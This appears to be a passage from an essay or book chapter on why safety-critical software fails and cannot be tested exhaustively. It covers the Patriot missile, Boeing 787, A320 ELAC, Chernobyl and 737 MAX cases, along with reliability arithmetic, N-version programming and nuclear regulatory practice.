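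A slow clock does not necessarily spoil the tracking, because the prediction depends on the difference between two times, and an error common to both cancels out. The numerical analyst Robert Skeel explained in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) why the error did not cancel in this case. Programmers adapting the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles had added a more accurate way to convert the clock's count, but had not put it in everywhere it was needed. The program therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the partial improvement made an old and mostly harmless fault dangerous.

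William Orr's *Patriot info* (1991), an online post summarising an article in *Aviation Week*, reported that the system did not display the Scud even though the crew had received word of it by voice and data link. This evidence is second-hand. The article attributed the failure to the Scud flying faster than the program's limits allowed, but the Scud's absence from the display also fits GAO's explanation. The system missed a real threat, the opposite of the failure in 2003, when Patriots attacked friendly aircraft.

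The Army had known about the problem for two weeks. Israeli forces had recorded data from their own Patriots, which American commanders had avoided doing for fear that the recorders might shut the system down. The Israeli data, which reached the Army on 11 February, showed that the window had moved by 20 per cent after eight hours of continuous running. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so it would reach 50 per cent after about 20 hours, when the radar would no longer find the target, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours.

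Army officials had modified the software by 16 February. On 21 February they told Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the window, but did not say how long was too long. They assumed that nobody would leave a battery on for long enough to matter. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock to zero in a minute or two. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud struck.

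The designers expected a Patriot battery to spend only a few hours in one place before moving to avoid attack. They designed it mainly to defend against aircraft, and GAO notes that nobody had used it against Scuds before. At Dhahran, the Army kept a battery running in one place for days to defend against missiles, so a requirement that had been reasonable in the 1970s no longer matched how the system was used.

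### Two hundred and forty-eight days

Software can also fail when a counter passes the largest number it can store. The American aviation regulator, the FAA (2015), warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its alternating-current electrical power after running continuously for 248 days. The fault was in a software counter in the generator control units, the computers that manage the aircraft's generators.

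The FAA's summary of the fault gives neither the size of the counter nor what it counted, but the number of days gives a strong hint. A signed 32-bit number, a very common type in software, uses one bit for plus or minus and has a largest value of 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If the counter went up by one every hundredth of a second, then

2,147,483,647 ÷ 100 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 248.55 days

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. One more step takes the counter past its limit, and in the usual arithmetic the value jumps to −2,147,483,648. Other designs would fit as well, such as an unsigned 32-bit counter that goes up 200 times a second, but a signed count of hundredths is the likeliest explanation.

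After the overflow, each control unit went into what the FAA calls failsafe mode and stopped supplying power. That is a sensible response to a fault in one generator, since the others can carry on. But all the units ran the same program. A Flightglobal report copied in a pilots' forum thread, *Boeing 787 integer overflow bug*, explains that the four units for the engine-mounted generators would shut down together if they had been running for the same length of time. This common-cause failure could make the aircraft lose control.

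Boeing discovered the problem in laboratory testing, according to the FAA notice quoted in HeraldNet's *FAA says software problem with Boeing 787s could be catastrophic*. Airlines rarely leave an aircraft powered for eight months, and the counter reset to zero whenever a crew or mechanic switched everything off. The FAA first required a repeated maintenance task to cut the power. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced that task with a requirement to install new software.

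### Five seconds over the Gulf

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), gives the duration as four to five seconds, after which the autopilot corrected the movement. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from an account by the American accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reproduced in an unofficial archive, NTSB Reports (2025).

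Suspicion fell on one of the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, which move the surfaces that control its pitch and roll. JetBlue's report to the regulator, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, lists a pitch fault in the second ELAC. Mechanics replaced the unit, tested the system and found no further faults.

Four weeks later Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The company's *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) told airlines that the weakness affected one version of the ELAC, model B with software L104. At worst, the fault could move the elevators, the surfaces that tilt the nose, hard enough to overstress the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to return to an earlier version, L103+, before the next flight. The European regulator, EASA, made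 this compulsory the same day, 28 November, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where the work could be done.

About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, roughly half the A320 family in service. By 1 December, Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 still needed modification. Industry sources told RNZ (2025) that the recall meant a fairly short stop to reload the older software for about two-thirds of the affected jets. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 might need the change. The FAA estimated the labour at three hours, or $255, for each of those aircraft.

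A high-energy particle that strikes a chip can flip a single bit in memory from 0 to 1 or back. The usual defence is to have several computers calculate the same thing and outvote the one with a wrong answer, but software can also protect against flipped bits. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, the safety engineer Daniels (2026) describes how he and his colleagues stored three copies of every critical value in the landing-gear software of the Airbus A380, one of them with every bit reversed. If a particle damaged one copy, the program could detect the damage and restore the value from another. On this account, a program that lets one flipped bit move an aircraft's elevator has a design fault, even though the particle strikes at random.

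Daniels guesses that L104 added a function that no other channel checked and that the software did not protect its data well enough. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes L104 as an update meant to protect against loss of control in flight.

Nearly a year after the flight, the cause remains unproven. According to the NTSB, Airbus's preliminary assessment identified a concern with the software's design as a "possible contributing factor". EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the agency's emergency order in July 2026, used the same phrase about a malfunction of the computer. The new order kept the ban on L104 and allowed airlines to install other approved versions besides L103+. The BEA summary does not mention radiation and says the movement probably happened while control was switching from one ELAC to the other. That could still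 fit Airbus's explanation if a corrupted value caused the switch or passed through undetected during it.

Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus cite this difference. Their complaint, reported in AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, alleges that JetBlue already knew of a recurring problem across its fleet when the ELACs switched over. No court or investigator has confirmed this. The recall was still reasonable on the evidence of November 2025, because going back to the old software was easy and the worst case was the loss of an airliner.

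### Why a good record was misleading

Leveson writes that the Therac-25's software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and that AECL mistook this reliability for safety. When users asked about testing, the company's quality assurance manager cited 2,700 hours, but questioning revealed that he meant hours of use. During most of those hours, operators probably made no corrections within the eight seconds, so the hours provided almost no evidence about what would happen when someone did.

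Restarts made the Patriot and the 787 seem more reliable than they were, because users were unknowingly clearing the error before it could grow. A Patriot battery that moves every few hours restarts its clock each time, as does an airliner that mechanics switch off for maintenance. A thousand eight-hour runs add up to 8,000 hours of operation but never test the hundredth hour of a single run.

The A320 fits this pattern less well. Airlines had flown the aircraft for decades, but mostly with earlier versions of the software, which according to Airbus did not have the weakness. Daniels is surprised that the trouble came so soon after the release of L104. If he is right about the cause, the mistake was to trust a new program because of its predecessor's record, much as AECL had done with the Therac-20.

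For statistical reasons, any failure-free run can support only modest claims about rare failures, even if it tested the right program under the right conditions. The conditions can also change while the program stays the same. At Tyler the operator became faster with practice, and at Dhahran the Army left a mobile battery in one place for days. Neither change would have looked like a modification that required new tests.

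## Dangerous design features that operators were not told about

Most of the software faults described above surprised their makers as much as their users. At Chernobyl in 1986, and on the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, the designers knew about a dangerous behaviour but the operators did not. Even the designers did not always know how dangerous it was. In principle, a known danger should be easier to deal with than an undiscovered fault, because somebody already has the information.

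### How a shutdown could add power

Chernobyl's fourth reactor, in Soviet Ukraine, was an RBMK, a type in which water flows past the fuel in tubes that run through a large stack of graphite. The graphite slows neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction going. The water carries away heat but also absorbs some neutrons. When the water boils, the steam absorbs fewer neutrons, so the power can rise and boil more water. Engineers call this a positive void effect. It was strongest in a core with well-used fuel and few control rods inserted.

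Most of the 211 control rods entered the core from above. Each had a section that absorbed neutrons, and nearly all had a length of graphite hanging below it. When an operator raised the absorber, the graphite kept water from filling the space. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so this made the rod a more powerful control.

The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) gives the dimensions that caused the problem. The core was 7 metres high. When a control rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below. In an emergency shutdown the rod moved down, and the graphite pushed the lower column of water out of the core. The chain reaction briefly slowed at the top, where the absorber was entering, and sped up at the bottom. The rod moved at 0.4 metres a second, so the graphite took about three seconds to displace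 the water. The rod took 18 seconds to insert fully.

A shutdown could raise the power of the whole reactor if too many rods started from the top. Operators measured rod insertion with the reactivity margin, roughly the number of fully inserted rods that would absorb as many neutrons as all the partly inserted ones together. Calculations after the accident showed that with a margin of 30, a shutdown strongly suppressed the chain reaction. With a margin of 15, it had only a weak effect for the first six seconds, and with a margin of 7, it increased the chain reaction for the first eight seconds.

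### What the designers learned in 1983

Engineers measured this effect in late 1983, during the first start-ups of a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and of Chernobyl's fourth reactor. A Soviet commission chaired by Nikolai Shteynberg described the response in a 1991 report, which the IAEA printed as an annex. The Kurchatov Institute, the design's scientific supervisor, warned in writing that an emergency shutdown at reduced power might speed up the reaction, and that closer study would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The start-up teams proposed redesigning the rods and, until that was done, limiting how many the operators could fully raise.

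The chief design organisation told the plants in 1984 that it intended to impose such a limit. At most 150 rods could be fully raised, and the rest would have to stay at least half a metre inside the core. Nobody added the limit to the operating procedures. It would not have been enough anyway, because by the commission's estimate it still allowed a margin of only three to five rods. Many of those who knew about the effect apparently believed that the conditions in which it mattered would never occur.

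The operators needed the chief engineer's permission to let the margin fall below 26 rods, and at 15 they had to shut the reactor down at once. But the procedures presented the margin as a way of keeping power evenly spread through a very large core, without explaining that the emergency shutdown depended on it.

The crew could not easily see the margin either. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to process its measurements. No alarm sounded when the margin fell too low.

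Obeying the rule could also be dangerous, because shutting down meant inserting the rods from the top, which was unsafe when the margin was low. An operator who noticed late that the margin had fallen far below 15, and then shut down the reactor as instructed, could set off the accident.

### The test on 26 April 1986

The crew was preparing to test whether a turbine slowing down after a power cut could briefly keep the cooling pumps running. At 00:28 the reactor's power dropped unexpectedly to about 30 megawatts, for reasons that remain disputed. The operators brought it back to 200 megawatts, well short of the 700 in the test plan. Xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core, so the operators had to raise more rods to compensate. Engineers at another plant later calculated from a magnetic tape that the margin had fallen to 8, a figure the crew probably did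 not know.

The test began at 1:23:04. Thirty-six seconds later an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Shteynberg's commission could not establish why, since none of the readings it recovered warranted a shutdown. Within three seconds, alarms signalled that power was rising too fast. In one calculation, power reached 31 times its starting level after six and a half seconds, or 64 times with slightly different starting conditions. Fuel channels burst, and the pressure lifted the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover and jammed the rods about halfway down. Thirty-one people had died by August and the authorities had evacuated 135,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*.

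### Two verdicts on the operators

In Vienna that August, Soviet experts blamed the accident on an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the staff. They acknowledged the positive void effect but did not mention the rods. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the IAEA, found this account plausible and based its first report on it.

In its revised report of 1992, INSAG-7, INSAG withdrew several of its charges against the operators. No rule had prohibited running the reactor below 700 megawatts or running all eight main pumps at once. The procedures required the crew to disable an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines at such low power. INSAG had said in its first report that this shutdown would have saved the reactor, but now thought it might have destroyed the reactor half a minute earlier, because it would have sent in the same rods.

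The IAEA's advisers still faulted the operators for letting the margin fall below the permitted minimum and for changing the test on the spot when the reactor was in a very different condition from the one planned. With almost every rod fully raised, even well-designed rods would have been slow to stop a power surge. These criticisms are fair, since a crew need not know about graphite and water columns to understand that improvising a test on an unstable reactor is unwise. But Shteynberg's commission pointed out that a crew could reach the same state without breaking a rule. If the reactor automatically cut its power when the margin was 26, xenon could bring the margin below 15 within about an hour, and any shutdown after that could have had the same result.

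Investigators still disagree about what started the surge. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes one view that the slowing pumps started it by letting water boil at the bottom of the core, and another that the rods did. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test and later went to prison, objected in the same magazine that power did not rise while the pumps were slowing, and Shteynberg's commission agreed with him on this. The reactor's design institute calculated that the rods alone could not have damaged the fuel, but the commission doubted the accuracy of its methods. INSAG considered the rods probably decisive, but added that the exact trigger did not matter much because the reactor should not have had a known defect that could have destroyed it.

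The repairs are further evidence against the first verdict. Less than six weeks after the accident, the authorities had announced the main technical changes, including a minimum margin of 30 and a stop that kept most rods 1.2 metres inside the core. Later they installed rods that left no water column at the bottom. The designers could hardly have chosen these measures so quickly if the staff's mistakes had been the only cause.

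### How MCAS worked

The Boeing 737 MAX was the latest version of an airliner that first entered service in the 1960s. Its engines were larger than those of its predecessor, the 737 NG, and sat further forward. When the aircraft flew with its nose unusually high, the engines tended to push the nose up further, and the control column became too easy to pull back. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make the MAX handle like the NG.

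MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. A small vane on each side of the nose measured the angle, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. If that vane stuck at a high reading, the software would push the nose down even when the aircraft was flying normally.

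In Boeing's original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees, and only when a second measurement confirmed an extreme manoeuvre. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also needed help at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to cover this, removed the requirement for a second measurement and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. Pilots might encounter this stronger version just after take-off.

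The limit also applied to each activation separately. A pilot could interrupt MCAS with the trim switch on the control column, but if the vane still showed a high angle, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. Two activations that the pilots did not counter would move the stabiliser a total of 5 degrees, close to its limit.

### What Boeing left out

In 2016, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) records that the company also rejected an MCAS indicator light. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, but they drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and criticized the FAA as well as Boeing.

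The pilots should at least have had a warning when the two vanes disagreed. Boeing intended this alert to be standard, and the manual described it. Because of a software mistake, it worked only on the roughly one in five aircraft whose owners had bought an optional angle display. Boeing discovered this in 2017, decided that the alert was not essential to safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020. It did not tell the airlines or the FAA until after the first crash. Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, the missing alert gave false reassurance, because a crew who had read the manual would take its absence to mean that the vanes agreed.

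Boeing had a commercial reason to say little about MCAS. It had promised airlines that pilots of the older 737 could move to the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training. Its contract with Southwest Airlines included a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required simulator training. Describing MCAS, a new flight-control function, in the manual would have raised questions about whether pilots needed that training.

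Boeing's engineering argument for not telling pilots about MCAS had some merit. Pilots already knew to respond to a runaway stabiliser by switching off its electric motor and turning a wheel in the cockpit by hand. Boeing reasoned that if MCAS went wrong, the crew would see the stabiliser moving and follow this procedure, whatever the cause. Nuclear plants adopted a similar principle after Three Mile Island and rewrote their emergency procedures around symptoms. This approach works as long as the crew can recognise the symptom and has time to act.

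Boeing assumed that pilots would begin to respond within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabiliser would have travelled about 1 degree by then and the full 2.5 degrees after ten seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken ten seconds to respond in one case, with "catastrophic" results.

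### What the crews faced

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Bali to Jakarta with an angle-of-attack vane that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, the crew eventually switched off the stabiliser motor and completed the flight. They had never heard of MCAS, so this flight is the best evidence for Boeing's argument that pilots could handle a failure without knowing about the system, but they needed several minutes rather than the four seconds Boeing had assumed. Afterwards they reported the faulty speed and altitude readings, but not that they had switched off the motor. They also had no alert to report that the vanes disagreed, so the mechanics had little to direct them to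 the faulty one.

The same aircraft took off the next morning as flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the captain kept countering it with the trim switch while the crew searched their checklists. He then handed the controls to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. All 189 people on board died.

The symptoms did not closely match those in the procedure. Pilots expected a runaway stabiliser to keep moving, but this one stopped whenever they trimmed and restarted a few seconds later. On earlier 737s, pulling back hard on the column also stopped the stabiliser from driving the nose down, but Boeing had disabled that protection while MCAS was active. When Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, it reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the shaking column and conflicting instruments that a failed vane would also cause.

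The FAA responded with an emergency order that described the symptoms and repeated the existing procedure but still did not name MCAS. Boeing named it to airlines a few days later. When a vane failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, the crew therefore had information that the Lion Air pilots had lacked. They switched off the stabiliser motor, as the order required. But the nose was already too low, and with the engines still at take-off power, the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the trim wheel too hard to turn by hand. The crew apparently switched the motor back on, MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

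Critics correctly note that the Ethiopian pilots should have reduced the engines' power, but this also means the safeguard depended on two people carrying out several steps promptly and in the right order while false warnings went off.

### When a person counts as a safeguard

Designers who rely on an operator to catch a failure should have to justify that choice as they would justify relying on a valve. The operator must know that the function exists and what it can do at its worst. The operator also needs a reading that distinguishes this failure from others that call for a different response. Finally, the corrective action must still work in the condition the machine will have reached by the time a surprised operator responds.

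At Chernobyl, a franker manual would have helped only if the crew could also have seen the reactivity margin. Once that margin was very low, the standard response, shutting down the reactor, was itself dangerous. The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 had been told what to do but could not complete the procedure. Operators therefore need to be told about dangerous features, but telling them can be far from enough, and a person who knows all the relevant facts may still trust a machine too much.

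Representatives of the Kurchatov Institute conceded after Chernobyl that "the safety of nuclear power plants cannot be based on instructions". They wanted reactors to shut down automatically when a critical measurement passed its limit. Boeing's redesign of MCAS also relied less on the crew. The system now compares both vanes, acts only once for each high reading, and cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the column. In January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

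## Why testing cannot show that such faults are absent

A program that has run for a thousand hours without failing could still fail later. The run is some evidence of reliability, and a short calculation shows how strong that evidence is.

### How long a failure-free test must run

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of *r* failures an hour. Its chance of running for *t* hours without a failure is then

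*e*^(−*rt*)

A system that is only just bad enough to reject, with a rate of exactly *r*, can therefore still pass a test of *t* hours by luck. To claim a rate below *r* with confidence *c*, testers must run the system long enough to reduce the chance of such a lucky pass to 1 − *c*. Setting *e*^(−*rt*) equal to 1 − *c* gives

*t* = −ln(1 − *c*) ÷ *r*

To claim with 99 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would need about 4.6 billion hours without a failure (−ln(0.01) is about 4.6), or about 525,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than 500 years. Even if the 2,700 hours that AECL cited for the Therac-25 had been free of failures, they would have supported only a claim, with the same confidence, of less than one failure in about 590 hours.

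*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives one catastrophic failure per billion hours as the most frequently quoted limit for civil airliners. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. This limit excludes software faults. Littlewood and Strigini object that if engineers put numbers on every other risk, they have no good reason to exempt software.

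The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that the test inputs resemble those the system will meet in service, which was not true of the Patriot at Dhahran. It also assumes that nobody changes the program. A repair can introduce a fault worse than the old one, so testers have to start counting again to reach the same confidence in the repaired program.

### Finding the last bug

Engineers normally fix the faults they find, so the failure rate should fall as testing goes on. Reliability growth models use the record of past failures to predict the rate after the latest fix. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined whether these models could reduce the testing time needed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

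In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed faults. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to reduce the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight to one in a billion, assuming the program handles ten inputs a second. Finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years. Estimates for the experiment's other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

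The waits are so long because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Someone who has no prior opinion about a program and sees it run for *t* hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours. To expect a million hours without failure after testing for only a thousand, that person must have believed before the test that the program was that reliable. A company's good record makes up for only a little of the missing testing. If a development method has succeeded on all of its *n* previous projects, the same reasoning gives the next project a chance of success of (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After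 ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in twelve.

A program may be far more reliable than anyone can show before it is put into use. Some complex products have turned out to be extremely reliable, but their makers learned this only after many copies had been in use for a long time.

Systems that act only rarely are an important exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a month and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, they could test it to the one-in-a-billion level in 16 days. They doubt that many real-time systems are this easy to test. A reactor's shutdown system comes closer to this case than an aircraft's flight controls do, because testers can simulate the occasions when it must act.

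### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Another remedy, called N-version programming, is to have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions together and decide the output by vote. If the versions fail independently, three mediocre programs can make a highly reliable system, and testers need only measure the modest failure rate of each.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in an experiment published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every version on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested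 program.

Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 such cases. Eight versions failed together on two cases.

Students at different universities had made the same mistakes. To check whether three points lay on a straight line, some measured the angle at one of them, but forgot that it could be 180 degrees as well as zero. This caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. The 200 tests had not caught such faults. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may catch individual slips more easily than shared misunderstandings.

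Two programs can fail together even if their authors never influence each other. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are simply harder than others. Suppose that one input in 100 is hard, that each program has a one in ten chance of getting a hard input wrong, and that no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. But both fail on

1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

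of inputs, a hundred times more than the one in a million that independence would give. That is nearly the same result as for the two pressure sensors earlier, which shared a tenth of their failures.

Engineers cannot safely assume that shared failures are rare just because a long test has revealed none. Butler and Finelli imagine program versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably still show no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability a thousandfold.

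### The critics and a repeat with AI programmers

Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment's programming process was casual, its 200 acceptance tests were inadequate and its problem was too small to allow much variety. They also argued that better discipline would have eliminated most of the student programmers' faults. In their own experiment, six teams working under stricter rules produced only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

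Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that independence depends on whether versions fail on the same input, and that different faults can make them do so. The critics had published counts of faults but no failure rates, so they had not tested independence. The critics' 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. A NASA experiment in which one of the critics, John Kelly, took part had since also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. Its 20 versions were written by a method close to the critics' own.

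The reply is convincing on independence, but voting still greatly reduced failures in the experiment, and Knight and Leveson never claimed it was useless. Their versions failed on average on 7 inputs in 10,000, while groups of three taking a majority vote failed on 4 in 100,000. Three independent versions would have failed only about once in a million. Voting also adds a new source of failure, because the machinery that compares the channels can go wrong. Johnson and Butler report in *Design for Validation* that this machinery caused many of the in-flight anomalies on the AFTI F-16, an experimental fighter.

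In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI programs that write code. They combined 23 language models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting versions passed the first 200 tests. In the next million cases, two or more versions failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many versions made the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

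Voting again reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very poor version, which accounted for more than half of the individual failures. Nearly a third of the groups still failed on some inputs, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three versions share.

### What a proof establishes

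A test checks one input at a time, while a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. Engineers write the specification in a formal language with exact rules, then prove, usually with a computer's help, that the program always meets it. They can also prove a single property, for example that a system never gives a certain output unless two of its parts agree. Such a proof could have exposed the Therac-25's skipped check on every 256th pass, but only if someone had thought to require the check every time.

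Littlewood and Strigini see two weaknesses in this method. The proof may contain an error, though they expected better tools to reduce this risk. The more basic weakness is that a proof relies on a written description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong. The program for the imaginary tank with the outdated pressure limit would pass such a proof, and the tank would still burst. Similarly, a proof that MCAS followed its specification would not have protected an aircraft with a faulty vane.

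Boeing could have discovered that mistake only by asking whether the specification made sense for the aircraft and its pilots. A formal specification can make its consequences easier to see, but nobody can prove that it includes every condition that matters. A system that learns its task from examples may have no complete specification to check.

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini knew of no software problem for which proofs gave practically complete assurance. Proofs now give stronger assurance for some well-understood tasks. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers with random programs and found that every ordinary compiler translated some of them wrongly. In CompCert, a compiler whose makers had largely proved it correct, they found such errors only in the parts that the proof did not cover. But compilers are unusually well suited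 to proof, because computer scientists can state exactly what a compiler should do.

### Parnas and the missile shield

President Reagan's disputed Strategic Defense Initiative, proposed in 1983, called for a defence against nuclear missiles that would have been very hard to specify or test. Much of the planning centred on weapons and sensors in space. David Parnas, a leading software engineer who had long advised the US Navy, joined a government panel on the computing the system would need. He resigned in June 1985 and explained why in eight short essays, published that year as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

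Parnas did not object to military software in general. His argument was that this system combined several unusual difficulties:

- Its designers could not know in advance how the enemy's missiles and decoys would behave.
- Its network of computers had to keep working while the enemy destroyed parts of it.
- Nobody could test the whole system realistically before the war in which it had to work.
- The battle would be too short for anyone to correct the program.

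Engineers usually make large programs dependable by using them and repairing the faults they find, but they would not be able to do this with the missile shield. Parnas did not expect formal proof, artificial intelligence or new programming languages to make up for that. He concluded that the United States and the Soviet Union would both keep adding weapons, because the United States could never trust the shield enough to give up its own missiles and the Soviet Union could not safely assume that the shield would fail.

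The panel he had left, later called the Eastport Study Group, agreed that the centralised designs then under discussion were a mistake. It proposed many battle stations that would work largely on their own, so that engineers could test one or a few and infer how the rest would behave. Frederick Brooks, one of the best-known writers on managing software projects, told Congress he saw no reason existing methods could not produce the software. Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories pointed to the telephone network as a large distributed system that already worked reliably. Other defenders said the shield need not be perfect, since even a leaky one would make an attacker less sure of success.

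The panel's reply was the strongest of these, because separate stations would limit the damage from a local failure. Parnas answered that the stations would still need each other's data, for instance to tell warheads from decoys, and that they could affect one another through the battle even without exchanging messages. Identical software would also give every station the same design faults. The comparison with telephones is weaker, because millions of people use the telephone network every day and report its failures, and it does not have to work under missile attack. Even so, Littlewood and Strigini note that its switches met their target of at most three minutes' downtime a year only until a large outage in January 1990.

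A missile shield that misses one missile in ten may still have military value, but a software fault could disable the whole shield at once. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded in *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988) that the proposed system had a significant probability of failing catastrophically the first time it fought a real battle. The United States never built the system in that form, so nobody can check the prediction.

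Nuclear command systems already in use raise a similar problem. In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), the computer scientist Alan Borning pointed out that the American and Soviet systems had never operated with both sides on high alert. Neither country's exercises could reproduce an opponent who was watching and reacting. If one side dispersed its bombers as a precaution, the other side's sensors would detect the movement, and its response would become new input for the first side's system. Years of quiet operation would reveal little about how the two systems would behave together in a crisis.

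### How nuclear regulators live with the limit

Some test results would take half a million years to obtain, so nuclear regulators limit how much safety may depend on one program. For a single system that contains software, the international standard IEC 61226 suggests a failure rate of about one in 10,000 demands (occasions on which the system must act) as the lowest that makers should claim, even if they have followed the strictest rules. By the same formula, testers need about 46,000 simulated demands without a failure to support that claim with 99 per cent confidence, which would take about a month at one minute each.

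If a plant needs better protection than this, it needs a second system of a different kind. Britain's Sizewell B has a backup that works without software, alongside the large computerised protection system described earlier. A simple backup also makes the arithmetic easier, as the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how the arrangement of the two systems leads to a formula that any engineer can calculate. Suppose that the main system fails on a fraction *p* of demands, and that there is a probability *q* that the backup contains any fault that could ever make it fail. If the backup has no such fault, it always works. If it has one, the engineer can assume the worst, that it fails whenever the main system does. The chance that both fail on a demand is then at most

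*p* × *q*

If *p* is one in 10,000 and *q* is one in 100, their product is one in a million. Multiplying them does not rely on the mistaken assumption that two programs fail independently, because *q* is the chance that the backup contains any fault at all. But *q* has to come from judgement, supported by the backup's simplicity and perhaps a proof. The calculation no longer holds if both systems follow the same mistaken requirement.

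In the United States, the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) states that most digital control systems in reactors "cannot be fully tested". Since 1993, applicants have had to consider what would happen if a shared fault disabled the digital protection system during each accident in their safety analysis. If the fault would disable a safety function, the plant must have a different means of performing either that function or another that can replace it. The 1993 policy allows applicants to use realistic assumptions instead of worst-case ones because the NRC regards such a failure during an accident as very unlikely.

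In 2022 the NRC's staff asked for more flexibility, and the commissioners approved the change with edits in May 2023. Applicants may now use risk estimates to justify their protection against shared faults, and in some cases may leave out a separate automatic backup. The NRC added this policy to its guidance for reviewers in May 2024.

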